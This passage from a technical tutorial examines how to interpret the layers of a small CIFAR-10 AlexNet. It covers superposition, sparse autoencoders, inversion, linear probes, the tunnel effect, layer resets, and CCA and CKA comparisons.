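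Activations after a ReLU can't be negative, so this triangle could occur in the small AlexNet only before the ReLU. Afterwards, feature directions can only overlap positively, and a bias has to remove the interference. Suppose greenness has the direction (1, 0), horizontal edges (0, 1) and wheels (0.71, 0.71). When one feature is active at strength 1, the wrong readings never exceed 0.71, so subtracting 0.75 from every reading brings them below zero. But a green patch with horizontal edges and no wheel produces the activations (1, 1). Its wheel reading before the subtraction is 1.41, higher than either of the correct ones, so a later layer using these readings would respond as if a wheel were present.

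Trained networks don't always develop superposition. Bereska and colleagues compressed networks that reverse or sort short sequences, and performance collapsed before the networks stored more features than dimensions. They suggest that the features in these tasks are active too often to overlap. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) leaves open whether superposition still arises in networks with several layers.

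A wide MiniAlexNet may also not need to pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. In the experiment by Staats and colleagues, about 30 combinations of the 300 first-layer channels were enough to preserve training accuracy on CIFAR-10. That leaves many dimensions unused, although the network could still have packed more than 30 features into those 30 dimensions.

### Rotating a layer

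If the features in a layer had no special relation to its units, a random direction would be as easy to interpret as a unit. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They multiplied the 256 activations at each position by a random rotation matrix, which produced 256 mixtures of all the channels. They then labelled the mixtures with Network Dissection, as they had the original channels.

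A full rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a matching unit by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it less. The number also fell in AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on a second dataset of place images.

Rotation doesn't remove any information. If the next layer multiplies the original activations h by W, we can replace W with WQᵀ, and

$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh)=Wh$$

so the answers stay exactly the same. The researchers also checked that training can cope with a rotated layer. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy on the places task was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones.

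This is good evidence that features in that layer don't point in arbitrary directions. It also shows that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal interpretability. The features probably align with units because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the unit axes a role in the computation that other directions lack.

The test doesn't show that every feature has its own unit. A random mixture of 256 channels is a weak baseline, because it gives most channels a small weight and blends dozens of patterns. A carefully chosen direction across three or four channels might match a concept better than any single channel. The result is also compatible with superposition, since a layer could have many features aligned with single units and many more spread across several units.

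For heads, the patches that most strongly activated one rotated direction looked consistent, but over the whole image collection that direction matched heads less well than the best single channel did. Looking only at the top patches might have hidden this difference.

The small AlexNet could behave differently from a MiniAlexNet with batch normalisation. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to the places network, its accuracy hardly changed (50.5% compared with about 50.0%), but far fewer units matched a concept. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Morcos and colleagues similarly found that networks with batch normalisation have far fewer class-selective channels.

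We could repeat the test on the small AlexNet's second block by rotating the 64 channels after response normalisation and adjusting the weights of the first fully connected layer to compensate. The test would take minutes if we used colour labels or class selectivity instead of Network Dissection's full vocabulary.

### Splitting a channel by its inputs

When a unit responds to unrelated things, we can examine its inputs from the previous layer. Hesse and colleagues assume that clocks and cauliflowers excite the same channel through different channels in the previous layer. For each class that depends on the channel, they compute how much each previous-layer channel contributes to its activation on average. If the lists of contributions for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5, they count the channel as polysemantic. For clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47.

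They then split the channel into two copies. One copy loses the connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the other loses those that matter mainly for clocks. Both copies keep the connections in neither group, so these count twice. Subtracting a third channel with only these shared connections corrects the double counting and keeps the network's output the same.

Across all the polysemantic channels found in the penultimate layer, each copy averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation on images of its own class, and between −9% and −21% on images of the other class. Activation maximisation also gave cleaner pictures for the clock and cauliflower copies, although some cauliflower texture remained in the clock picture.

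The split shows that a channel has two sets of inputs, but not that it tracks two features. For example, a second-layer filter that detects edges of either polarity receives dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges through entirely different channels, but the single word "edge" describes what it detects. Similarly, a unit for wheels might receive different inputs for cars and trucks. We also can't tell from a successful split whether superposition or rotation caused the mixture.

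Hesse and colleagues needed class labels to find the two sets of inputs, but the method in *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) works without them. It groups the cases in which a unit responds most strongly by which previous-layer units contributed, then splits the unit into one subunit per group and divides its weights among them. The subunits' activations always add up to the unit's original value before the ReLU. The method covers fully connected layers and 1 by 1 convolutions, so in the small AlexNet it would apply to the two hidden fully connected layers but not to the 5 by 5 filters.

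### Training a sparse autoencoder on a convolutional layer

Splitting works on one unit at a time, so it can't find a feature spread thinly over a whole layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns a large set of directions across all the layer's units and rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few of them.

In a convolutional layer, each position in the image provides one sample. For the small AlexNet's second convolution, a sample is the list of 64 activations at one of the 14 × 14 positions, so one photograph gives 196 samples and the training set gives 9.8 million. A green patch at the top left and the same patch at the bottom right count as two examples of one feature, which is appropriate because the layer applies the same filters at every position. In the first fully connected layer, each photograph provides a single sample of 384 activations.

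In the version that Bereska and colleagues use, the autoencoder turns a sample x into a longer list z and then back into an approximation x′:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad x'=\sum_{i=1}^{D}z_i d_i$$

The vectors dᵢ are the learned directions, and D is usually several times the number of units. They set D to four times the number, which would be 256 here. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

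The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation of the directions, which pushes most of the zᵢ to zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce 64 activations perfectly using 128 directions, one along and one against each unit axis, and we would learn nothing from them.

If a single direction of length 1 is present with strength a, the penalty makes the best z equal to a − λ/2, so the autoencoder always underestimates the strength. Larger values of λ also erase weak features.

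Whether the directions match real features depends on how rarely those features occur. Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder recovers the true features in the limit where almost no two are active together. In general, the autoencoder shrinks some features and loses others. Their proof assumes that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of separate features and leaves out the sparsity penalty.

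The reconstruction can also lose information that the network uses. Bağcı and colleagues replaced activations in DINOv2, a large vision network, with the output of several kinds of autoencoder. A basic sparse autoencoder reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 84.3% to 77.6%, and most newer designs reduced it to between 81% and 83%. They also measured how similar the images that most activate each direction or unit are to one another. The basic autoencoder's directions scored lower than the original units (19 compared with 36), but newer designs scored considerably higher than the units. A disappointing result from a basic autoencoder on a CIFAR-10 network might therefore be due to the autoencoder rather than the network.

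### Counting the directions

Bereska and colleagues use the autoencoder to estimate how many features a layer stores. They add up each direction's activation over all samples s, divide by the total to get its share pᵢ, and take the exponential of the shares' entropy H(p), which has the same formula as in the class selectivity score:

$$p_i=\frac{\sum_s|z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s|z_{j,s}|},\qquad F=e^{H(p)}$$

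If 100 directions have equal shares, F is 100. If one direction has half of the total and 50 others divide the rest equally, F is only about 14. Rare and weak directions therefore add little to F. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units, N. They interpret a value above 1 as more features than the layer can hold without interference.

They checked the measure on 100 toy models that represented 20 features with 5 units. Its values correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the models' weights. In small fully connected networks trained on an artificial task, dropout reduced F by up to half, as we would expect if redundant copies of features had taken up the space.

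Their results for CIFAR-10 come from a ResNet-18, which is much deeper than the small AlexNet and uses batch normalisation. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it. Adversarial training cut F by up to 50% in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep layers. In a ResNet-18 a quarter as wide, F still fell in the early layers, though by less, and no longer rose in the deep layers.

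These are changes relative to the normally trained network, so we can't tell from them whether F exceeded the number of channels in either network. Bereska and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from absolute counts, which depend on the size of the autoencoder and the strength of its penalty. In one of their tests, F levelled off as D grew when λ was at least 0.1, but kept growing when λ was 0.01. They recommend comparing networks only under identical settings.

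Even with identical settings, adversarial training may lower F without changing the features. If it halves all the activations in a layer, a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.2 did before. Rescaling each layer's activations to the same average size before training the autoencoder would remove this problem.

A high ratio can also come from a single continuous property, rather than from unrelated features sharing units. Suppose two units encode the orientation of an edge as a point on a circle. An autoencoder with eight directions could space them evenly around the circle and use each equally often. This would give F = 8 and a ratio of 4, even though the layer stores only one property, in the two dimensions it requires.

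*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of overlap structural because it reflects a real relation between the features. It calls overlap incidental when two unrelated features share dimensions only because they seldom occur together. A list of separate directions doesn't distinguish structural from incidental overlap, or show that the eight edge directions form a circle.

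### Suppressing interference

If a network relies on superposition, preventing interference should lower its accuracy. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tested this, mainly on CIFAR-10, in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*. They used this indirect test because they consider it nearly impossible to observe superposition directly in networks trained on such images. They added a function called SoLU to several compact networks. SoLU multiplies each activation by its softmax weight, which favours the largest activation, so activations of 3, 1 and 1 become about 2.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A normalisation step then rescales the result.

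The effect depended heavily on the architecture. Accuracy dropped by nearly 50% in networks with the building blocks of MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, which expand the number of channels, filter each one separately and then reduce the number again. It dropped by about 1% with the blocks of ConvNeXt, which filter the channels before expanding them. Some networks became much less sensitive when batch normalisation was replaced with layer normalisation, which uses the activations for one image instead of a whole batch.

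The experiment supports the conclusion that the sensitive networks need several moderately active channels at once. Hollard and colleagues go further, concluding that these networks depend on interference and that batch normalisation amplifies it. But SoLU would also damage a layer with no superposition. If one channel responds to green with an activation of 3 and another responds to horizontal edges with an activation of 1, SoLU nearly erases the edge signal, even though the two features don't interfere.

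The small AlexNet doesn't have blocks like these, and its response normalisation is probably too weak to suppress small activations as SoLU does.

### More than one valid decomposition

Finding a set of interpretable directions doesn't establish that the network uses those directions and no others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits Leask and colleagues (2025) with the objection that the features a sparse autoencoder finds are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity.

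In the triangle of three features, for example, the three directions add up to zero, so we can subtract the same amount from all three strengths without changing either unit's activation. Strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same activations as strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A method that uses only the activations can't determine which set is correct. The sparsity penalty selects the second set because its total is smaller, but the researcher chose to prefer smaller totals.

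The directions an autoencoder finds can also depend on its size and its random starting weights. A small autoencoder might find one direction for wheels, while a larger one finds separate directions for car wheels and truck wheels, and both could reconstruct the layer well. Bağcı and colleagues trained three copies of an autoencoder intended to be stable on the same data, each from different starting weights, and the matched directions had an average similarity of 87%. Their own method of splitting units reached 92%.

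Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the space spanned by a group of directions can be reproducible even when the individual directions aren't. So a claim that the small AlexNet's second layer has a two-dimensional space for edge orientation might hold up better than a claim that it has a feature for edges at exactly 30 degrees.

The success of sparse autoencoders is also weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) consider it unclear how strongly the interpretable features these methods find support the hypothesis. An autoencoder could find the same features if the layer had merely rotated them, and it returns a list of directions even for an untrained network.

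None of these studies trained a sparse autoencoder on a CIFAR-10 AlexNet. The second convolution has only 64 channels, so training dozens of autoencoders on it would take little compute, even while varying the starting weights, the number of directions and the sparsity penalty. We could keep the directions that recur across autoencoders and subtract one of them from the activations at every position. If removing a recurring "wheel" direction lowered the scores for automobiles and trucks much more than removing a random direction of similar strength, that would be evidence that the network uses the "wheel" direction.

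## What does each layer keep, and what does it make easy to read?

Inversion and linear probing both use all of a layer's activations at once, so we don't have to decide beforehand whether its features lie along single units or along other directions. Inversion reconstructs the photograph from the activations as closely as possible, which shows what information the layer still keeps. A linear probe is a very simple classifier trained to predict the class from the same activations. Reconstructions can get worse in later layers while the probe's accuracy improves. For example, a frog reconstructed from a late layer may be a green smear, even though a probe identifies frogs better there than at any earlier layer.

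### Rebuilding a photograph from its activations

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder network for each layer of an AlexNet that had already learned to classify ImageNet. The AlexNet's weights stayed fixed. A decoder f takes the activations h and produces an image by repeatedly doubling the size of its maps and filtering them. Its training minimises the average squared error over photographs x, and the best possible decoder is

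$$f(h)=\mathbb{E}[\,x\mid h\,]$$

which is the average of all the photographs that could have produced those activations. If a pixel is white in half of these photographs and black in the other half, the decoder makes it mid-grey. Blur therefore marks the places where photographs with the same activations differ.

Reconstructions from the five convolutional layers looked much like the original, with less fine detail at each layer. Reconstruction quality dropped most at the first fully connected layer, where the error was about twice that of the fifth convolutional layer. Reconstructions from all three fully connected layers, including the 1,000 class scores, still showed the colours and rough positions of objects.

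An earlier method by Mahendran and Vedaldi searches for an image whose activations match a given set, much as activation maximisation searches for an image that produces a strong response. Its pictures from the upper layers were sharper than the decoders' but lost colour and position. The decoders recovered both from the same layers, so one method's failure to reconstruct something doesn't prove that the layer has lost it.

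A decoder can also add information that is not in the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one on a hand-designed description of edges computed from greyscale images, and it still gave grass and sky the right colours because it had learned what photographs usually look like. It also restored overall brightness, which that description leaves out. The small AlexNet's preprocessing removes overall brightness too, so a decoder for this network might produce a plausible brightness that no unit encodes.

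However, the decoder can recover colours from AlexNet's class scores without guessing. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple, and the decoder reproduced the right colour each time. Setting the five largest scores to zero did little harm to the reconstructions, so most of the information came from the many small scores. The small AlexNet has only ten scores, so its output probably preserves much less.

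In the first fully connected layer, replacing every non-zero activation with the same constant produced almost the same image. The image therefore depended far more on which units were active than on how active they were. This was true only after training for classification with dropout, so it may not hold in a small AlexNet trained without dropout.

### How much the architecture forces a layer to lose

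Some loss is unavoidable because later layers have fewer values than the image. The copy of AlexNet that Dosovitskiy and Brox used takes 154,587 pixel values and has 9,216 activations after its last pooling step. The small AlexNet takes 2,352 pixel values and has 3,136 activations after its second pooling step, so its convolutional blocks could keep nearly the whole image, although ReLUs and pooling will discard part of it. The first fully connected layer, with 384 units, is the first with fewer values than the image.

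To find out how much of the information loss came from training for classification, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the AlexNet and the decoder together to reproduce images. Reconstructions from the fifth convolution became almost perfect. The architecture could therefore have passed on much more information than it did, but the network had learned to discard the rest when trained to classify.

Even then, reconstructions from the first layer were fairly poor, because its filters move four pixels at a time and pooling follows. Removing the four-pixel stride reduced the error a good deal. The small AlexNet's first-layer filters move one pixel at a time, so it should lose less information at this stage.

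Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, object that rebuilding the whole image mixes the losses of every layer up to that point with the decoder's bias towards typical photographs. They measure one layer at a time instead. For each convolutional layer, they take the patch of its input beneath one filter position and fit a linear decoder that rebuilds the patch from the layer's outputs at that position. The score is

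$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}$$

so 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than guessing the average patch. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 in the fifth.

Random filters preserved more than trained ones in all five layers, by 0.10 on average. Most of this difference seems to come from how often the units are inactive. Shifting the biases of the random filters so that each channel was active as often as its trained counterpart lowered recovery by 0.09.

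A layer may keep information even when the score at one position is low. In the small AlexNet's second convolution, each patch has 1,600 numbers and each position has only 64 outputs, so a linear decoder can recover at most 64 directions from one position. But the whole layer has 12,544 inputs and 12,544 outputs, and neighbouring patches overlap, so nearby positions may keep information that one position loses.

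### Why less information can be easier to read

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the original classes. For ten classes, a probe computes ten weighted sums of the activations and picks the class with the largest sum. Training a probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

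A deeper layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer below, because it receives nothing else. If X is the image, Y the activations of one layer and Z those of the next, then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Yet probe accuracy usually rises with depth. A small example shows how both can be true.

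Suppose a patch has contrast −2 (a dark-to-light edge), 0 (no edge) or 2 (a light-to-dark edge), each equally often, and we want to detect edges of either kind. A linear classifier can only put one threshold on the contrast, so it gets at most two of the three cases right. If the next layer outputs the absolute value of the contrast, a threshold of 1 gets all three right. Accuracy rises from 67% to 100% even though the layer has discarded the direction of the edge.

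Alain and Bengio first tested a network with two convolutional layers, one hidden fully connected layer and an output layer, much like the small AlexNet but trained on handwritten digits. After training, the probes' test error fell at almost every step through the network. Before training, it already fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Digits are an easy task, but the result shows that probe accuracy can rise with depth even in an untrained network.

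In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. Each probe received every channel's average over the image, which meant three numbers at the input and between 256 and 2,048 at later layers. The extra numbers alone would probably have reduced the error. But error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks with 1,024 channels each, so the layers were making the classes easier to separate.

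The small AlexNet has the opposite problem, because its layers get smaller with depth. A probe on the 12,544 activations after the first pooling has about 125,000 parameters, while a probe on the second hidden layer has fewer than 2,000. The larger probe can fit accidental patterns in the training images. Averaging each channel over the image would make the early probes smaller, but it would also discard information about position, which the first fully connected layer can use.

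### Probes on CIFAR-10 networks

A linear classifier on the raw pixels gets 32.1% of CIFAR-10 images right, according to *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026). In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) fitted linear classifiers to the layers of a VGG network that classifies 93.6% of test images correctly. The network has 13 convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they fitted each classifier to 10,000 training images. The classifiers' test accuracy rose up to the eighth of the 15 layers and changed little afterwards.

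The later layers may still help separate the hardest pairs of classes. Hoyt and Owen also mapped each layer with t-SNE, a method that places images with similar activations close together. Cats and dogs, the pair that the full network confuses most, stayed joined until the second-to-last layer. A probe might separate two groups that touch on such a map, so probe accuracy on cats versus dogs alone would be a better test.

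*Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a more flexible, nonlinear readout. It divides a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 into five stages. Accuracy was typically highest with the top one or two stages removed, so the last stages usually did not make the classes easier to read.

### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) argues that sufficiently large classifiers split into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the extractor's output and add little accuracy. The paper defines the start of the tunnel as the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% by a stricter standard. The table gives the paper's results for CIFAR-10.

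| Network | Layers | Reaches 95% at layer | Reaches 98% at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 |

In the fully connected network and VGG-19, the number of directions with appreciable variation fell inside the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. To test the effect of this compression, Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on the same CIFAR-10 networks to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other categories. In most experiments these probes did best at the last layer before the tunnel and got steadily worse inside it, which shows that the tunnel had made properties that distinguish other objects harder to read.

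This compression may explain an odd result from Spiridonov and colleagues. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance in the input to a VGG16's last convolutional layer when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, but only 75% when it was trained on CIFAR-100. The difference was almost the same with random filters in that layer, so it must come from the layer's input. At that depth, a CIFAR-10 network's activations vary along so few directions that almost any filters preserve them.

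Adding layers to a fully connected network only lengthened the tunnel, which still began at layer 4. Training on fewer classes also lengthened it, and VGG-19 reached the threshold one layer earlier with 30% of the CIFAR-10 classes. Masarczyk and colleagues also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch on two five-class tasks, and accuracy fell only when the network was shorter than the original extractor. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) builds on this result to identify unnecessary layers during training.

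### Is the small AlexNet deep enough for a tunnel?

Masarczyk and colleagues tested only fully connected, VGG and residual networks. In their 13-layer fully connected network, the extractor took up four layers. The small AlexNet has only four hidden layers in total, so it has little room for a tunnel.

The small AlexNet's convolutions also cover less of the image. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists receptive fields for a VGG with the same early layout as VGG-19. A unit in that network's seventh layer covers 40 pixels across, which is wider than a CIFAR-10 image. A unit in its fourth layer covers 14, close to the 15 pixels of the small AlexNet's second convolution. By receptive field size, the small AlexNet's last convolution therefore falls within VGG-19's extractor.

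The two hidden fully connected layers could still form a short tunnel. Hinton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which had no hidden fully connected layer, did slightly better than the small AlexNet. The ten or so outliers in the fully connected weight matrices of other CIFAR-10 AlexNets are also weak evidence of compression to about one direction per class. Neither result settles the question. Hinton and colleagues' network also had an extra convolutional layer and trained its filters together with the classifier.

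A probe on the 3,136 activations after the second pooling would test this directly. With cropping and weight decay, the small AlexNet's final accuracy is 81.2%, so the 95% threshold is 77.2%. If the probe reached that threshold, both hidden fully connected layers would count as a tunnel by the definition above. Probing only the last hidden layer would not test this, because the network's output layer is already a linear classifier on it, so any good probe there must come close to the final accuracy. We should also check whether CIFAR-100 classes become harder for a probe to read across the two layers.

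### Edges, then parts, then objects

In the textbook account, the first layers of a convolutional network detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine parts into whole objects. Papers often repeat this without testing it. For example, *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (Erkek, Balci and Halay, 2026) reports training a network with six convolutional layers to about 75% validation accuracy. It says the early layers "are expected to capture edges", the middle ones parts and the final ones classes, but the measures it lists are loss and accuracy, which can't confirm this.

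Some evidence supports a progression from simple to complex features. Yu and colleagues mapped the patches that produce similar activations in two layers of a VGG trained on ImageNet. In the eighth convolutional layer, neighbouring patches shared a texture or simple shape, such as fur, water or slanting lines. In the thirteenth, neighbouring patches showed the same kind of thing, such as cars, insects or dogs' faces. The researchers judged this by eye from three regions of each map. The channels that responded to the cars included some for windows, bonnets and wheels, so parts and objects appeared in the same layer rather than in successive ones. Network Dissection found few units for parts in any layer of an AlexNet.

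*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a different order, based on probes of a ResNet152 with photographs from 300 classes. Accuracy at telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124, while accuracy on the 300 classes peaked only at the end of the network. This progression from broad categories to narrow ones could occur without any units that respond to parts of objects.

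Colour and rough position are simple properties, but inversions can still recover them from the last layer of the ImageNet AlexNet. Deeper layers may therefore add complex features without removing the simple ones.

Probes for class can't settle whether the layers progress from edges to parts to classes, because they don't measure edges or parts. For the small AlexNet, we could train separate probes at every layer for the direction of the strongest edge, the presence of a wheel and the class. An algorithm can compute the edge direction from the pixels, and CIFAR-10 supplies the class labels, but people would have to label the wheels. The textbook account predicts that the three accuracies peak in that order: edge direction, wheel, class. However, the network has only two convolutional layers, so it hardly has room for three separate stages.

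### When the probe does the work

A probe has weights of its own, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned to compute. Spiridonov and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about how to deal with this. Some prefer the simplest possible probe, so that they can credit its success to the layer. Others prefer the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates what the layer contains. The simple probe suits the question of what is easy to read from a layer, and the powerful one suits the question of what the layer contains at all.

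Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher invents a task whose arbitrary answers stay the same in training and testing, then trains the same kind of probe on it. For CIFAR-10, we could sort the photographs into 100 groups by average colour and randomly assign each group one of the ten class names. If a probe scores 80% on the real classes and 30% on the invented task, most of its success comes from how the layer arranges the classes. If it scores 80% and 75%, it can evidently learn almost any rule from those activations. Giving every photograph its own random label wouldn't work, because the training labels wouldn't help predict the test labels and every probe would score about 10%.

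Spiridonov and colleagues used a simpler control for their patch decoders. They shuffled the patches to pair activations with the wrong ones, then scored the decoder on new data. Their larger nonlinear decoders averaged R² scores of 0.11 to 0.12, which is surprisingly high when nothing links the activations to the targets. They had hoped for scores below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases, but only 58% met that threshold. Their main results use the linear decoder.

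Even a probe that passes its control task shows only that a property can be read from a layer, not that the network uses it. A layer can also be essential when its probe accuracy is low. In Hoyt and Owen's VGG, probe accuracy at the first layer was far below the final accuracy, but a separate analysis of each layer's contribution ranked that layer as the most important of the 15.

### Resetting one layer of a trained network

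Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested which layers a trained network needs. They reset one layer at a time to the random weights it had before training, left the other layers as trained, and measured the test error without retraining. They call a layer critical if the reset ruins the network and ambient if it makes little difference.

In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, resetting a single later layer to its initial weights did little harm, while resetting an early layer did much more. Fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern more weakly, and resetting their later layers did less harm when the layers were wider. Training therefore matters most in a VGG's early layers, where probes perform worst.

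An ambient layer still contributes to the network's accuracy. A fully connected network trained on handwritten digits stayed accurate when any layer after the first was reset to its own starting weights, but giving any layer fresh random weights reduced accuracy to chance, because the other layers had adapted to that layer's particular starting weights. A reset therefore tests whether the network depends on the changes training made to a layer, but it can't show that the network would work without the layer.

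The most detailed figures are for residual networks. Their critical layers are spread through the network, often in the transition blocks, where the feature maps shrink. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with those blocks left untouched.

| Network | As trained | One block reset, average | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
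| ResNet-101 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Every entry in the last column is the same because removing the blocks leaves the same short network each time. A residual block adds its output to a copy of its input, and resetting the block leaves that copy unchanged. The small AlexNet has no such copies, so the results for VGG and fully connected networks are a better guide to it.

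Layers that can each be reset alone with little loss of accuracy usually can't all be reset together. Resetting all the ambient blocks at once ruined the deeper residual networks, although resetting about half the layers, carefully chosen, did much less damage. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers of a VGG-19 together, accuracy fell sharply, even though the tunnel adds little that a probe can detect. The output layer was trained on the tunnel's compressed activations and can't use the activations that the reset layers produce.

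The same test on the small AlexNet would need only a saved copy of the starting weights and five runs through the test images. The first convolution would probably be critical. The later layers are harder to predict, because Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that networks with little spare capacity depend on all their layers. For example, Thamm and colleagues' fully connected CIFAR-10 network lost eight percentage points of accuracy when they reset its second hidden layer to its starting weights. If the small AlexNet's second hidden layer is ambient, an accurate probe there would be little evidence of what that layer had learned, since its random starting weights would do nearly as well.

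## How do the layers differ from one another and from those of another network?

Two small AlexNets trained from different random starting weights will have about the same accuracy, but they may not have learned the same features. To compare their layers, researchers check whether photographs that produce similar activations in one network's layer also do so in the other's. They can compare two layers of one network in the same way. Other measures describe the activations within a single layer, such as how many dimensions they span and how tightly each class clusters.

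### Why units can't be matched one by one

The order of units in a layer is arbitrary. In the small AlexNet's first fully connected layer, we can swap any two units together with their incoming and outgoing weights, and all ten class scores stay the same. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 12 in one network to resemble unit 12 in another, a problem that *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) calls a key challenge in analysing hidden layers. Matching each unit to its most similar counterpart doesn't fully solve this, because a feature represented by one unit in the first network may be spread over several in the second. Two layers of the same network usually have different numbers of units, so their units can't all be paired one to one.

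We can compare two layers without matching their units by comparing how similar photographs are to one another in each layer. We run n photographs through the network and write one layer's activations as a matrix X, with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's mean. The matrix XXᵀ has n rows and n columns, and each entry is the dot product of two photographs' activations, which measures how similar they are in that layer. Reordering the units or rotating the activations doesn't change these entries. If Y holds another layer's activations for the same photographs, YYᵀ is the same size as XXᵀ however many units that layer has, so we can compare the two matrices entry by entry.

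### Canonical correlation

An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the photographs. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The similarity score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

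The score stays the same if we reversibly stretch, rotate or shear either layer, which seems desirable because the next layer's weights could undo the change. However, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure with this property can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent units as there are photographs. With that many units, some weighted sum can reproduce any list of values, so the correlations are perfect whatever the layer encodes. The small AlexNet has 12,544 activations after its first pooling step, more than the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set.

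Two variants of CCA are designed to be more robust. SVCCA first drops the directions in which a layer's activations vary least, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activations.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) depends much more strongly on how far the activations vary in each direction. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

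where the columns of X and Y have mean zero and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between those two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if we rotate a layer or multiply all its activations by the same number.

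As an example of CKA, two layers process four photographs: a green frog, a brown frog, a green truck and a brown truck. Layer X has one unit, whose values, (1, 1, −1, −1), separate frogs from trucks. Layer Y has the same unit and a second one, whose values, (1, −1, 1, −1), separate green from brown. YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, so the numerator of CKA, the sum of their squares, is 16. The denominator is the norm of XᵀX times the norm of YᵀY. XᵀX is 4, and YᵀY has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is 4√2, or 5.66. CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66) = 0.71.

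Shrinking the second unit tenfold, to (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), lowers the norm of YᵀY to 4.0002 and raises CKA to 0.99995. A linear probe can still separate green from brown perfectly, with a weight ten times as large.

To see how CCA differs, suppose a third layer, Z, has the frog unit and a unit with the values (1, −1, −1, 1), which separates photographs by whether they were taken from the left or the right. Y and Z share one of their two distinctions, so their canonical correlations are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. CKA is also 0.5. If we shrink the second unit of both layers tenfold, CCA stays at 0.5 but CKA rises to almost 1.

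Kornblith and colleagues make the weighting explicit. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal direction, up to a constant, and let uᵢ list the photographs' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

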